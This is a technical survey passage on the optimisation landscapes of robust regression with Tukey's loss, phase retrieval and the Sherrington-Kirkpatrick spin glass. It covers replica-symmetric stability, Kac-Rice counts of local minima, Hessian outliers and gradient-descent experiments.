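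### Tukey's loss

The labels are $y_i=x_i\cdot w_*+\varepsilon_i$, where a few of the noise terms $\varepsilon_i$ are very large. Tukey's loss rises with the size of the prediction error $t$ up to a cutoff $\kappa$ (the scale $\xi$ in the earlier table) and stays at $\kappa^2/6$ beyond it. Up to the cutoff, its slope and curvature are

$$\ell'(t)=t\Big(1-\frac{t^2}{\kappa^2}\Big)^2,\qquad \ell''(t)=\Big(1-\frac{t^2}{\kappa^2}\Big)\Big(1-\frac{5t^2}{\kappa^2}\Big).$$

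Near zero the loss is almost half the squared error. It stops curving upwards at $|t|=\kappa/\sqrt5\approx0.45\kappa$ and curves downwards most strongly near $0.77\kappa$.

An example whose error is beyond the cutoff contributes nothing to the gradient. This removes the influence of corrupt labels, but also of good examples that the current parameters happen to predict badly. One setting of the parameters can therefore fit some of the examples and ignore the rest, while another fits a different subset, and both can be local minima.

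### A rate function for local minima

Let $\rho=\|w-w_*\|/\sqrt d$, the square root of the estimation error $e$. It is the typical size of the prediction error that wrong parameters cause on fresh data. Montanari and Saeed use the Kac-Rice formula to show that the expected number of local minima with a given $\rho$ and training loss is at most about $e^{-n\Phi}$, for a rate function $\Phi$ that depends on both. Even a single minimum is exponentially unlikely where $\Phi$ is positive, but the bound allows exponentially many where $\Phi$ is negative.

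Montanari and Saeed use the term "rate trivialisation" for the case where $\Phi$ is zero at one point and positive everywhere else. All local minima then have the same estimation error and training loss in the limit of large $d$. They also expect the minimum to be unique, which is a stronger property, but do not prove it.

The AT condition enters through the formula for $\Phi$. Describe a candidate minimum by the joint distribution $\nu$ of the noise and of $v=x_i\cdot(w-w_*)$ over the training examples. Without regularisation, the rate is

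$$\Phi(\nu)=\max_s\Big\{D(\nu\,\|\,\pi_s)+\frac1{2\alpha}\big(\log z-z+1\big)\Big\},\qquad z=\frac{\alpha s^2\,\mathbb{E}_\nu[\ell'^2]}{\rho^2}.$$

Here $\pi_s$ is the distribution that the replica-symmetric theory predicts for a response $s$. We get it by taking Gaussian values of $v$ with standard deviation $\rho$ and applying the proximal operator to account for training on each example. The relative entropy $D$ is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise.

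If we choose $s$ so that $z=1$, which is the earlier equation $e=\alpha s^2\,\mathbb{E}[\ell'^2]$, the second term vanishes and leaves a relative entropy. So $\Phi$ cannot be negative, and it is zero only if $\nu=\pi_s$, meaning the candidate satisfies the replica-symmetric equations. However, the maximum is only over values of $s$ that are below $1/L$, where $-L$ is the lowest curvature of the loss, and that keep the AT quantity, computed with the candidate's distribution $\nu$, below 1. If the required $s$ violates either constraint, the argument fails and $\Phi$ may be negative.

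### The theorem and its constant

Montanari and Saeed prove that for any bounded region around $w_*$ there is a constant $\alpha_*$ such that, if $\alpha>\alpha_*$, all local minima in the region satisfy the replica-symmetric equations in the limit, apart from degenerate points such as those where almost every example has zero slope. If the equations have only one solution, the result is rate trivialisation. For Tukey's loss, the noise must take moderate values with positive probability, and the average curvature $\mathbb{E}\,\ell''(\rho Z-\varepsilon)$ must be positive throughout the region. The region also contains at least one local minimum for large $\alpha$, by a separate argument.

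(Strictly speaking, the theorem's smoothness assumption excludes Tukey's loss, because the third derivative jumps from $8/\kappa$ to 0 at $t=\kappa$. Rounding off the loss there should repair this.)

Ruling out critical points far from $w_*$ requires many examples. Close to $w_*$, where $\rho$ is at most half the root-mean-square slope of the loss, the value of $s$ that makes $z=1$ always satisfies the constraints. Farther away, the proof uses the slope of the risk instead. At a typical point at distance $\rho$, moving towards $w_*$ lowers the risk at a rate proportional to the average curvature $\mathbb{E}\,\ell''(\rho Z-\varepsilon)$. A critical point can exist there only if the training examples deviate from their usual distribution by enough to cancel this slope. The probability of such a deviation falls exponentially with $n$, while the number of places where it could happen grows roughly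 exponentially with $d$, so with enough examples per parameter, critical points far from $w_*$ are unlikely.

The resulting condition on $\alpha_*$ is explicit:

$$\alpha_*>\frac{9L_{\rm m}^2}{\big(\mathbb{E}\,\ell''(\rho Z-\varepsilon)\big)^2}\,\log\Big(\frac{4e_0\,\rho^2L_{\rm m}^2\,\alpha_*^2}{g^2}\Big)$$

for all $\rho$ between $g/(2L_{\rm m})$ and the radius of the region. Here $L_{\rm m}$ is the largest absolute curvature, $g$ a lower bound on the root-mean-square slope, and $e_0\approx2.718$. The average curvature never exceeds $L_{\rm m}$, so $\alpha_*$ is at least 90 for every loss. For Tukey's loss it is much larger, because the average curvature falls off like $1/\rho^3$. With the noise used in the experiments below, and a region just large enough to contain the starting points of gradient descent, the formula gives an $\alpha_*$ of nearly a million. The experiments suggest that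 about 5 is enough.

The theorem is useful mainly because it shows that a constant number of examples per parameter suffices. Earlier general results needed $n$ to grow like $d\log d$. *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses* (Mei, Bai and Montanari, 2016) compares the empirical risk with its average over data sets and shows that their gradients differ by at most about $\sqrt{d\log n/n}$ everywhere in a ball, with a similar bound for the Hessians. When these differences are small, the empirical risk has the same arrangement of minima as the average risk, which has a single minimum in robust regression. The logarithm appears because the bound must hold at all points of the ball at once, and the proof checks it on a very fine grid.

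At a fixed $\alpha$, the ratio $n/(d\log d)$ tends to zero as $d$ grows, so the older theorem does not cover this regime. Where it applies, its result is stronger. The minimum in the ball is unique, gradient descent converges to it exponentially fast from a wide range of starting points, and the inputs need not be Gaussian.

### The conjectured threshold

Montanari and Saeed conjecture that trivialisation begins exactly where the AT quantity reaches 1. They test this with $\kappa=1$, $\|w_*\|^2/d=1$ and noise that equals $\pm a$ with probability 0.49 each and $\pm10a$ with probability 0.01 each. The signal-to-noise ratio is $1/\operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon)=1/(2.98a^2)$. Most experiments use a ratio of about 2.73 ($a\approx0.35$), which they chose to put the predicted threshold near $\alpha=5$. The ordinary noise then lies just inside the range where the loss curves upwards, and the outliers,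 at about $\pm3.5$, lie far out on the flat part.

These settings test the theory rather than the merits of Tukey's loss. With plenty of data, Tukey's loss has an estimation error $e$ of about $0.65/\alpha$, worse than the $0.37/\alpha$ that least squares achieves despite the outliers. The cutoff $\kappa=1$ is too small for this noise, since the curvature has already fallen to a third of its maximum at errors of $\pm0.35$.

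Above the threshold, their numerical iteration converges to a solution with $A<1$. As $\alpha$ falls towards 5, $A$ rises to 1, and for smaller $\alpha$ they find no stable solution. A failed iteration doesn't prove that no stable solution exists, but the way $A$ approaches 1 suggests that the iteration fails because of instability.

The rise in $A$ comes from negative curvature. For large $\alpha$, Tukey's loss gives $A$ of about $1.02/\alpha$, almost the same as least squares. At $\alpha=5$, $A$ is 0.2 for least squares but has reached 1 for Tukey's loss. Near this point, the scalar equations give a response $s$ of roughly 0.8 and an error $\rho$ of roughly 0.3. About one training example in seven then has an error in the range where the loss has negative curvature, and these examples contribute nearly half of $A$. The proximal operator still has no jumps, which can occur only when $s$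 exceeds 1.25.

The rate function gives the same threshold without using the iteration. For $\alpha$ above about 5, $\Phi$ as a function of $\rho$ touches zero at one point and curves upwards around it. Near $\alpha=5$ this upward curvature disappears. For the spherical energies, the count of minima and the replicon condition also changed at the same point, but there both calculations were exact.

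Where $A<1$ at the right solution, Vilucchio and colleagues' theorem covers the global minimum, given small changes to the loss. It leaves open whether there are other minima nearby for $\alpha$ between 5 and $\alpha_*$. Nobody appears to have settled this question as of December 2026.

### Gradient descent from many starting points

Each run of gradient descent starts at a point with the right length, $\|w\|^2/d=1$, but a random direction. Montanari and Saeed scale the problem so that this is the unit sphere. In high dimension such a point is almost orthogonal to $w_*$, so $\rho\approx\sqrt2$. About half the examples then have errors above $\kappa$ and contribute nothing to the gradient, and another quarter lie where the loss curves downwards. At $\alpha=5$ the Hessian at the starting point has many negative eigenvalues, so the runs begin outside any convex region around the minimum.

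At every iteration, the algorithm tries the step sizes $1, 0.1,\dots,10^{-5}$ and takes the largest one that lowers the risk. It stops when the gradient norm is below $10^{-9}$. All runs met this criterion before the limit of 100,000 iterations, so differences between end points are not due to unfinished runs.

The main experiment used $d=200$ and a grid of sampling ratios and signal-to-noise ratios. For each combination, Montanari and Saeed generated 30 data sets and ran gradient descent from 30 starting points on each. They recorded the largest distance between any two end points and the number of distinct end points, treating two as the same if their relative distance was below 0.001. The runs on a data set almost always ended at the same point above the predicted threshold and at very different points below it.

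The threshold changes with the signal-to-noise ratio, and the transition in the experiments follows the predicted curve, which has no adjustable parameters. This is strong evidence for the condition. At $d=200$ the transition cannot be perfectly sharp, so the experiment does not rule out a true threshold slightly to one side of the curve.

In a second experiment, Montanari and Saeed used a single data set with $d=1000$ and computed the overlaps between all pairs of end points at $\alpha=2.5$, $3.5$, $4$ and $5$. (The text mentions 30 starting points and the figure caption 50.) The rank of the overlap matrix falls as $\alpha$ increases, and the end points merge as $\alpha$ approaches 5. The matrices for smaller $\alpha$ do not show which form of replica symmetry breaking occurs there, because the end points of gradient descent are not samples from the Gibbs measure.

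As a more detailed check, Montanari and Saeed computed all the eigenvalues of the Hessian at the end points for 50 data sets, with $n=10{,}000$ (so $d=2000$ at $\alpha=5$). The smallest eigenvalue comes very close to zero as $\alpha$ falls to the threshold, which agrees with the predicted lower edge of the bulk. This test could not have detected a negative outlier, since gradient descent almost never ends at a saddle. But if the predicted solution had been a saddle, the runs would have ended elsewhere, and their estimation errors and training losses would probably not have matched the theory.

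The gradient descent results match the predictions at $d=500$, where Montanari and Saeed averaged 100 runs for each $\alpha$. Above the threshold, the predictions come from the replica-symmetric equations. Below it, the predicted training loss is the highest loss below which the expected number of minima is exponentially small. The predicted estimation error is the value of $\rho$ that minimizes the rate function among minima up to that loss.

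The predictions below the threshold are only approximate, because the expected number of minima is exponentially large there and rare data sets dominate it. Where the upper bound on the count applies, the predicted loss is a lower bound on the true minimum, so gradient descent cannot reach a loss clearly below it on large problems. In a different problem with $d=512$, Maillard and colleagues found that counts of this kind can describe the minima that gradient descent reaches.

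### Distant minima

Even for large $\alpha$, the rate function for Tukey's loss is negative far from $w_*$. Trivialisation therefore holds only within a bounded region, and there may be exponentially many local minima outside it. Counting only minima with low training loss keeps the rate function non-negative to larger distances, so any distant minima should have a clearly higher loss than the one near $w_*$.

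A rough count may explain why distant minima can exist. At a large distance $\rho$, the share of examples with errors below $\kappa$ is about $0.8\,\kappa/\rho$. For $\kappa=1$ and $\alpha=5$, there are fewer such examples than parameters once $\rho$ exceeds 4. The parameters can then fit these examples almost perfectly, while the others add a constant loss and no gradient.

The starting points at $\rho\approx\sqrt2$ are well inside that distance, and Montanari and Saeed do not report runs from much farther away. Mei and colleagues had earlier run Tukey regression from starting points with a norm about five times that of the true parameter vector, using 480 examples and 80 parameters in one experiment. The runs converged to the same point, even with a large share of outliers. However, their cutoff was $\kappa=4.685$, so the starting points were about 1.1 cutoffs from the true parameter vector,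 compared with 1.4 in Montanari and Saeed's experiments.

Mei and colleagues' simulations of a binary classifier suggest that distant regions can matter. The classifier's loss also levels off for bad predictions, and the simulations kept the algorithm inside a fixed ball. When runs from different starting points gave different results, they had often ended on its boundary. A practitioner using a loss of this type should therefore keep the initial parameters small relative to $\kappa$, or start from the solution for a convex loss.

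### Other data and other losses

Montanari and Saeed's theorem requires Gaussian inputs, although without regularisation they may be correlated. Some evidence suggests that the inputs need not be Gaussian. *Long-Time Dynamics and Universality of Nonconvex Gradient Descent* (Han, 2025) shows that gradient descent follows nearly the same path for a broad class of inputs with independent entries as for Gaussian ones. The difference shrinks like $1/\sqrt\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is large and $d$ larger still, up to logarithms and a factor that can grow with the number of steps. This result is too weak to be informative at $\alpha=5$, so it does not show that the threshold is the same for non-Gaussian inputs.

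Mei and colleagues also trained their classifier on real credit records, with 690 examples and 14 attributes. Runs from different starting points converged to the same parameters exponentially fast. But we would expect them to agree with about 49 examples per parameter, so the experiment does not show how low that ratio can go before they stop agreeing.

Liu, Adhikari and Pandit (2026), in *Precise Asymptotics of Non-Convex M-Estimators*, later extended the theory to proximal operators with jumps. They study a variant of approximate message passing for a class of input matrices that includes Gaussian ones. The usual algorithm's correction term averages the derivative of the proximal operator and so omits the jumps. They add the jumps' contribution, which depends on the density of examples near a jump, and estimate that density from the data at every step. They prove that state evolution then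 describes the algorithm correctly for any fixed number of steps.

One of Liu and colleagues' applications is regression with the Cauchy loss at responses above 8, where the loss's proximal operator jumps. Since $A$ is infinite if examples lie near a jump, this extension reaches far beyond the region where the replica-symmetric solution is stable. But the theorem does not guarantee that the algorithm converges to a critical point of the training objective, and they do not count the minima.

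## Phase retrieval: descent that succeeds among bad minima

In the robust regression experiments, gradient descent became reliable at about the sampling ratio where the predicted minima merge into one. In phase retrieval, descent from a random start succeeds from a ratio of about 4, even though the expected number of bad minima stays exponentially large up to about 7.5. A single eigenvalue of the Hessian explains most of the difference between these two ratios, and the replicon condition does not detect that eigenvalue.

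### The problem and its loss

Many imaging instruments record the intensity of a wave but not its phase. The real-valued version of the problem is to recover a vector $w_*$ from the absolute values $|x_i\cdot w_*|$ of its projections on known random vectors $x_i$. There is no noise, and the estimate $w$ and the target $w_*$ both have squared norm $d$, so the search takes place on a sphere. Both $w_*$ and $-w_*$ fit the data equally well, so recovering either counts as success.

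Write $v=x\cdot w$ for the prediction and $v_*=x\cdot w_*$ for the true projection. Maillard and colleagues use the loss

$$\ell_a(v)=\frac{(v^2-v_*^2)^2}{a+v_*^2},\qquad \ell_a''(v)=\frac{12v^2-4v_*^2}{a+v_*^2},$$

mostly with $a=0.01$. The denominator keeps the curvature above $-4$, so the bulk of the Hessian always has a definite lower edge.

The global minima are $\pm w_*$, where the loss is zero and $v^2=v_*^2$. No example has negative curvature there, so the earlier argument for convex losses gives $A<1$ for every $\alpha>1$. At $\alpha=3$, for example, $A$ is about 0.35. The global minima therefore pass the replicon test easily at sampling ratios where descent from a random start still fails in high dimension.

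The bad minima that trap descent lie on or near the equator of the sphere, the set of points where the overlap $m=w\cdot w_*/d$ is zero. A random start also has $m$ close to zero. At these minima, the model's predictions match the training data surprisingly well, even though $w$ is almost orthogonal to $w_*$.

### One eigenvalue outside the bulk

A small random-matrix example shows how such a minimum can become unstable. Suppose the Hessian at some point is

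$$K=W+2.2\,I-\theta\,uu^\top ,$$

where $W$ is a symmetric matrix with Gaussian entries of variance $1/d$, $u$ is a fixed unit vector and $\theta\ge0$. Without the last term the eigenvalues fill the interval from 0.2 to 4.2, and the point is a minimum. The last term lowers the curvature along $u$ by $\theta$.

An eigenvector $x$ with an eigenvalue $\mu$ below the bulk satisfies $(W+2.2I-\mu I)\,x=\theta\,(u\cdot x)\,u$. Solving for $x$ and taking the inner product with $u$ gives

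$$1=\theta\;u^\top(W+2.2I-\mu I)^{-1}u .$$

Since $W$ has no preferred direction, the right-hand side is approximately $\theta$ times the average of $1/(\lambda-\mu)$ over the bulk eigenvalues $\lambda$. This average equals 1 at the lower edge, $\mu=0.2$, and falls towards zero as $\mu$ decreases. For $\theta\le1$ there is no solution below the edge. For $\theta>1$ there is exactly one,

$$\mu=2.2-\theta-\frac1\theta ,$$

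and the squared inner product of its unit eigenvector with $u$ is $1-1/\theta^2$. The appearance of this outlier at $\theta=1$ is the Baik-Ben Arous-Péché (BBP) transition, named after Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché.

| $\theta$ | Lowest eigenvalue | Curvature along $u$ | Squared inner product with $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 (bulk edge) | 1.70 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
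| 1.56 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 2 | −0.30 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

The point stops being a minimum at $\theta\approx1.56$, although the curvature along $u$ is still clearly positive there. The escape direction mixes $u$ with many low-curvature directions from the bulk.

The AT quantity $A$ is the same in every row. For this matrix, $A=g^2\approx0.41$, where $g=\frac1d\operatorname{Tr}K^{-1}\approx0.64$. One eigenvalue among $d$ does not change an average over all of them unless it is extremely close to zero. The outlier turns negative when $\theta g>1$, but $A$ does not depend on $\theta$.

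If the shift were 2 instead of 2.2, the bulk would touch zero and the minimum would be marginal. The outlier would become negative as soon as it left the bulk. The same happens in phase retrieval.

### The direction of the signal

In phase retrieval, $w_*$ corresponds to $u$. An example with a large $|v_*|$ has an unusually large component along $w_*$. It also tends to have low or negative curvature, unless the prediction $v$ is also large. The landscape therefore curves upwards less along $w_*$ than in other directions. More data narrow the bulk but do not remove this difference, so the outlier emerges as $\alpha$ grows.

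Maillard and colleagues derive an equation for the position of the outlier at any overlap $m$. At $m=0$ one can combine it with the equation for the response $s$ and write the two instabilities in the same terms. Let $c=s\ell''/(1+s\ell'')$ as before, and average over the training examples at the minimum. Then

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[c^2]=1\qquad\text{when the bulk touches zero,}$$
$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(1-v_*^2)\,c\big]=1\qquad\text{when the outlier crosses zero.}$$

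The first average, $A$, depends only on the distribution of curvatures. The second also depends on which examples have low curvature, and it is large if those examples have large $|v_*|$.

At the most numerous bad minima on the equator, the bulk touches zero at every $\alpha$ that Maillard and colleagues examined, both before and after the outlier appears. The first average therefore stays at 1 while the second passes through 1, and neither $A$ nor the shape of the bulk indicates that the outlier has appeared.

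### Three kinds of threshold

To locate the minima, Maillard and colleagues use the Kac-Rice formula for the expected number of critical points at a given overlap and training loss. The formula initially requires optimising over all joint distributions of $v$ and $v_*$, but they reduce the problem to finding eight numbers, which takes a laptop about a minute. The condition $A\le1$ enters as a constraint, as it does in the count for robust regression.

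A few negative eigenvalues do not change the count at exponential order, so the count would normally include saddles with a few escape directions. Maillard and colleagues exclude some of these saddles by also requiring nonnegative curvature along $w_*$. As the matrix example shows, this is weaker than requiring a positive outlier. They therefore obtain an upper bound on the number of minima and check the outlier separately.

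For $a=0.01$ and $m=0$, the predictions are as follows.

| Sampling ratio $\alpha$ | What changes on the equator |
|---|---|
| 2.76 | the bad minima with the highest loss acquire a negative outlier |
| about 4 | the most numerous bad minima do |
| 4.39 | the bad minima with the lowest loss do |
| about 7.0 | the condition on the curvature along $w_*$ starts to reduce the count |
| 7.49 | the expected number of minima becomes exponentially small |
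| none | saddles with few escape directions never disappear |

On this calculation, genuine bad minima survive for $\alpha$ between about 4 and 4.39, but they are outnumbered by points that have already become saddles. Between 4.39 and 7.49 the formula still predicts exponentially many minima, but all of them have a negative outlier. At $\alpha=6.5$, for instance, the growth rate is about 0.007, which gives about 36 expected minima at $d=512$, ignoring prefactors, but each should have an escape direction partly aligned with $w_*$. Maillard and colleagues still call 7.49 the trivialisation threshold, but note that the true transition occurs earlier.

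Symmetry probably explains why the saddles never disappear. With unlimited data, the risk depends only on $|m|$, so the equator is a flat ridge with zero gradient. Any finite $\alpha$ adds small random bumps to it. Along the equator, the bumps resemble a spherical random energy without a field, which has exponentially many critical points however small the bumps are. For large $\alpha$, the ridge slopes down towards $\pm w_*$, and descent can leave these points.

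The landscape is simpler away from the equator. At $m=0.4$, even the total number of critical points becomes exponentially small once $\alpha$ exceeds about 4.55. Larger values of $a$ generally raise the thresholds but leave their order unchanged.

### Why small systems succeed too early

In 2020, Stefano Sarao Mannelli and colleagues argued that descent in phase retrieval succeeds when the minima that trap it become unstable towards the signal, and that other bad minima do not matter. But descent succeeded in their simulations at much smaller $\alpha$ than this theory predicted. Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota (2024), in *From Zero to Hero*, found the reason by following the Hessian during the descent instead of only at its end.

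With $a=1$, the Hessian at a random starting point has an outlier whose eigenvector points partly towards $\pm w_*$ when $\alpha$ exceeds 1.13. At the states where descent gets stuck, such an outlier appears only when $\alpha$ exceeds about 6.55. Between these two values of $\alpha$, the landscape at first slopes down towards the signal, but descent then moves into a rougher region where the informative direction disappears. At $\alpha\approx5.05$, this direction lasts until time 3, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

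Whether descent can use the direction while it lasts depends on the dimension. The overlap starts at about $1/\sqrt d$ and grows exponentially,

$$m(t)\approx\frac{e^{kt}}{\sqrt d},$$

with a rate $k$ set by the negative curvature. Reaching an overlap of order 1 therefore takes a time of about $\log d/(2k)$. In the limit of infinite $d$ this is always too long, and descent is trapped. But the logarithm grows so slowly that doubling the required time means squaring the dimension, for example from 512 to 262,144. At any size that one can simulate, many runs gain a substantial overlap before the direction disappears.

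In one run with $d=2048$ and $\alpha=3.1$, less than half the infinite-dimensional threshold, the training loss quickly fell to a plateau. By then the overlap had reached about 0.4 in absolute value, and the Hessian still had one negative eigenvalue. The run eventually left the plateau and converged to $-w_*$. Over many runs with $d$ from 256 to 2048, the value of $\alpha$ needed for a given success rate increased roughly in proportion to $\log d$. A threshold measured at one value of $d$ would therefore underestimate the infinite-dimensional threshold.

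Bonnaire and colleagues also used this early direction to initialise descent. They started at the lowest eigenvector of the initial Hessian, which already overlaps substantially with $w_*$ when $\alpha$ is above 1.13. These runs recovered the signal once $\alpha$ reached about 2.14, and ended at points with partial overlap when $\alpha$ was between 1.13 and 2.14. Annesi, Bocchi and Cammarota found a BBP transition at initialisation in a generalisation of phase retrieval that allows overparametrised models, so the effect is not limited to a model that matches the data exactly.

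The choice of loss involves a trade-off. Lowering $a$ from 1 to 0.1 reduces the threshold at the trapping states from 6.55 to 4.65, so the bad minima become unstable with fewer data. But it also raises the threshold at the start from 1.13 to about 2.15, which makes the starting point less informative.

### Gradient descent at d = 512

To test their predictions without this early escape, Maillard and colleagues add a burn-in introduced by Bonnaire and colleagues. For the first 60,000 steps, they move $w$ back to a fixed overlap with $w_*$ after every step, which lets the loss fall without the overlap growing. They then remove the constraint and run ordinary gradient descent for up to 108,000 steps. The procedure has the same infinite-dimensional limit as plain descent, but it requires knowing $w_*$, so it can only test the theory, not solve the problem.

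They made between 1,000 and 2,400 runs for each combination of $\alpha$ and starting overlap, with new data and a new starting point each time. They counted a run as successful if the absolute value of its final overlap exceeded 0.99.

When descent fails, it seems to end at typical bad minima rather than rare ones. For failed runs with final overlaps near 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the average training loss lies within the predicted band and close to the value for the most numerous minima. The number of typical minima alone does not guarantee this result, because a few minima with large basins of attraction could trap most runs. Nobody has yet been able to calculate the basins.

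At $\alpha=3.5$ and $4.5$, the theory also reproduces the full distribution of Hessian eigenvalues, the distribution of the curvatures $\ell''$, and the joint distribution of $v$ and $v_*$. The last is the most demanding test. At a random point on the equator, $v$ and $v_*$ are independent Gaussian variables, but at the minima that descent reaches, $v$ tends to be close to $v_*$ or $-v_*$. The predicted and measured joint distributions look the same. The only visible discrepancy is at zero curvature, where the predicted distribution has a singularity that the simulations do not resolve.

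When descent starts on the equator, its success rate passes one half near $\alpha=4$, close to where the most numerous minima acquire a negative outlier. Counting minima without considering the outlier would have put the start of the reliable regime at $\alpha=7.49$, nearly twice as much data as is actually needed.

### How accurate the thresholds are

The agreement is weaker for $a=1$, where several estimates of the same threshold are available.

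| Estimate for $a=1$, starts on the equator | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|
| One-step RSB theory of the trapping states (Bonnaire and colleagues, 2024) | 6.9 |
| Outlier equations applied to simulated trapping states (same study) | 6.55 |
| Expected count of minima plus outlier equation (Maillard and colleagues) | 5.94 |
| Later finite-size analysis by Bonnaire and colleagues | 5.55 |
| Success after a burn-in, $d$ from 512 to 2048 (2024 study) | about 5.5 |
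| Success after a burn-in, $d=512$ (Maillard and colleagues) | 4.15–5.20 |

Maillard and colleagues cite the value of 5.55 from the published version of the 2024 study *The role of the time-dependent Hessian in high-dimensional optimization*. They also note that the success rate at $d=512$ rises only gradually for this loss, which makes the threshold hard to determine. The theoretical values differ from one another by almost 1, so the close match at $a=0.01$ may be partly luck.

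The theory is inaccurate partly because it calculates the average number of minima, which can far exceed the number for a typical data set. The predicted curvatures come from the same average, so the thresholds for the outlier are also affected. Maillard and colleagues expect a calculation for typical data sets to move these thresholds to smaller $\alpha$, which for $a=1$ would bring theory and simulation closer together.

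Another difficulty is about the dynamics. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that describing gradient descent by the marginal states it supposedly reaches gives the correct picture but is not exact in general, even in the limit of large $d$.

The discrepancies are largest for warm starts, where $w$ already has some overlap with $w_*$. As the starting overlap increases from zero, the observed threshold falls much faster than the predicted one, and descent succeeds where the theory still predicts stable bad minima. This is partly because failed runs drift towards the signal before they get stuck, so the right comparison is with minima at a higher overlap than the starting one. Maillard and colleagues made this correction, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. They attribute the rest to finite-size effects, which are harder to control for warm starts,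 and to the use of average counts.

They also announced an extended version of their paper with a one-step RSB analysis of the same landscape, but had apparently not released it by December 2026. According to their summary, the one-step calculation describes the minima less well than the count does, and makes qualitative errors in the joint distribution of $v$ and $v_*$ and in the Hessian spectrum. This would fit the 2024 result, where one-step RSB gave the threshold farthest from the simulations. Since the minima are marginal, the calculation may need more steps of RSB.

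Montanari and Zhou have since used full RSB to study a broad class of models trained on Gaussian data. Their formulas give the training and test errors that their message-passing algorithm can reach when the landscape has many separate near-optima, but they do not show when the bad minima of phase retrieval become unstable.

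## Where replica symmetry and ease of optimisation come apart

In phase retrieval, descent becomes reliable at a sampling ratio that the replicon condition does not identify. The condition is a worse guide to difficulty in some other problems. The SK model at zero temperature fails it, with an infinite $A$, yet an efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the model's lowest energy. Other problems satisfy the condition by a wide margin but have no known efficient algorithm.

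### Reaching the bottom of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick landscape

Simple methods do poorly on the SK model. Nearly all its local minima have an energy of about $-0.506$ per spin, far above the global minimum of $-0.763$. A better method starts by letting the spins be real numbers with $\sum_i\sigma_i^2=N$. The lowest energy is then $-1$, at the leading eigenvector of the coupling matrix, and taking the signs of its entries gives a spin configuration with energy $-2/\pi\approx-0.637$. Montanari (2018), in *Optimization of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Hamiltonian*, notes that the simplest semidefinite relaxation, a standard tool for such problems, does not improve on the eigenvector's lower bound of $-1$ for large $N$.

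For any $\varepsilon>0$, Montanari's algorithm reaches at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the optimal energy with probability tending to 1. It needs $C(\varepsilon)N^2$ operations, which is proportional to the number of couplings when $\varepsilon$ is fixed.

Montanari (2026) explains in *Spin Glass Concepts in Computer Science, Statistics, and Learning* that the idea comes from the tree of near-optimal configurations under full RSB. Averaging all the configurations below a branching point gives a vector $m$ whose entries lie between $-1$ and $1$, and $\|m\|^2/N$ is the overlap at which those configurations separate. At the root this vector is close to zero, and at the leaves its entries are $\pm1$. Each step from a branching point to one below it is orthogonal to the position reached so far, so a path down the tree is a sequence of orthogonal steps from the centre of a ball to its surface.

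The algorithm builds such a path without knowing the tree. Let $t=\|m\|^2/N$ grow from 0 to 1 in small steps of size $\delta$. At each step, the algorithm multiplies its previous step by the coupling matrix and subtracts the AMP correction. By state evolution, this gives a vector $u$ whose entries behave like Gaussian variables of variance 1, independent of those from earlier steps. The algorithm then moves spin $i$ by $\sqrt\delta\,g_iu_i$, where the factor $g_i$ depends on the earlier fields on that spin. This independence makes the steps orthogonal, so $t$ increases by $\delta$ if the mean of $g^2$ is 1.

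Each step lowers the energy per spin by about $\delta\,\mathbb{E}[g\,u^2]=\delta\,\mathbb{E}[g]$, because the couplings turn the previous step into $u$ and the new step is aligned with $u$. The total is

$$\frac EN\approx-\int_0^1\mathbb{E}[g_t]\,dt .$$

With $g=1$ for all spins, this is the eigenvector's energy of $-1$. But the entries of $m$ are then Gaussian, and about a third of them end up outside the interval from $-1$ to $1$. To prevent this, the algorithm must slow down the spins that are already close to $\pm1$ and move the others more. The mean square of $g$ stays at 1, so any variation in $g$ reduces its mean and costs energy. Parisi's solution supplies the best choice of $g$, which brings the energy to $-0.763$. A final pass rounds the spins one at a time, at negligible cost. (Montanari's first version works at a low positive temperature, where $t$ stops slightly short of 1.)

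The choice of $g$ is closely related to the AT quantity $A$, which was the slope of the curve $\Gamma$ at the overlap $q$ in the global test of replica symmetry. Under full RSB, the corresponding slope at each overlap equals the mean square of $g$ at that point of the path. Lopatto (2026), in *Full replica symmetry breaking in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, proves that in zero field this slope is exactly 1 over the whole range of overlaps. The algorithm therefore follows the marginal directions that invalidate the RS solution.

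All this requires the overlap distribution to have no gap, since the slope of $\Gamma$ would not stay at 1 across one. Montanari had to assume this in 2018, and Lopatto has since proved it for every temperature below the critical one. Suppose there were a gap between overlaps $a$ and $b$. Since $\Gamma(a)=a$ and $\Gamma(b)=b$, the slope would average 1 over the gap, and stability requires it to be at most 1 at both ends. Lopatto shows that within a gap the slope can only fall and then rise, so it would be below 1 in between and could not average 1.

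Chen (2026), in *FRSB in the SK spin glass*, extends the result to zero temperature with proofs that ChatGPT 5.6 generated, and concludes that the algorithm's assumption holds there too. It follows that for every $u$ from 0 to 1, there are two configurations of nearly minimal energy whose overlap is close to $u$.

The constant $C(\varepsilon)$ used to be a serious practical objection, because an earlier analysis of Montanari's construction gave a bound that grows like $\exp(O(\varepsilon^{-4}))$. *A Fully Polynomial Approximation Algorithm for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick Model* (Herman, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work to order $N^2/\varepsilon$ with a modified algorithm, provided that $N$ is at least of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ up to logarithms. This count, like Montanari's, excludes computing Parisi's solution, which is the same for all draws of the couplings.

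The instability does matter for sampling. Montanari's review reports that Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples from the Gibbs measure by small random changes, should mix quickly for $\beta<1$ and fail for $\beta>1$. In zero field, the RS solution also becomes unstable at $\beta=1$. Sampling is affected because it requires visiting the different parts of the tree in the right proportions, while optimisation needs only one path to the bottom.

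### The overlap gap property

Montanari's algorithm can produce pairs of configurations with any overlap between 0 and 1. If two runs are identical up to some $t$ and then continue in independent random directions, their final configurations have nearly the same energy and an overlap of about $t$. So if no near-optimal pairs exist at some overlap in this range, the algorithm cannot reach near-optimal energies.

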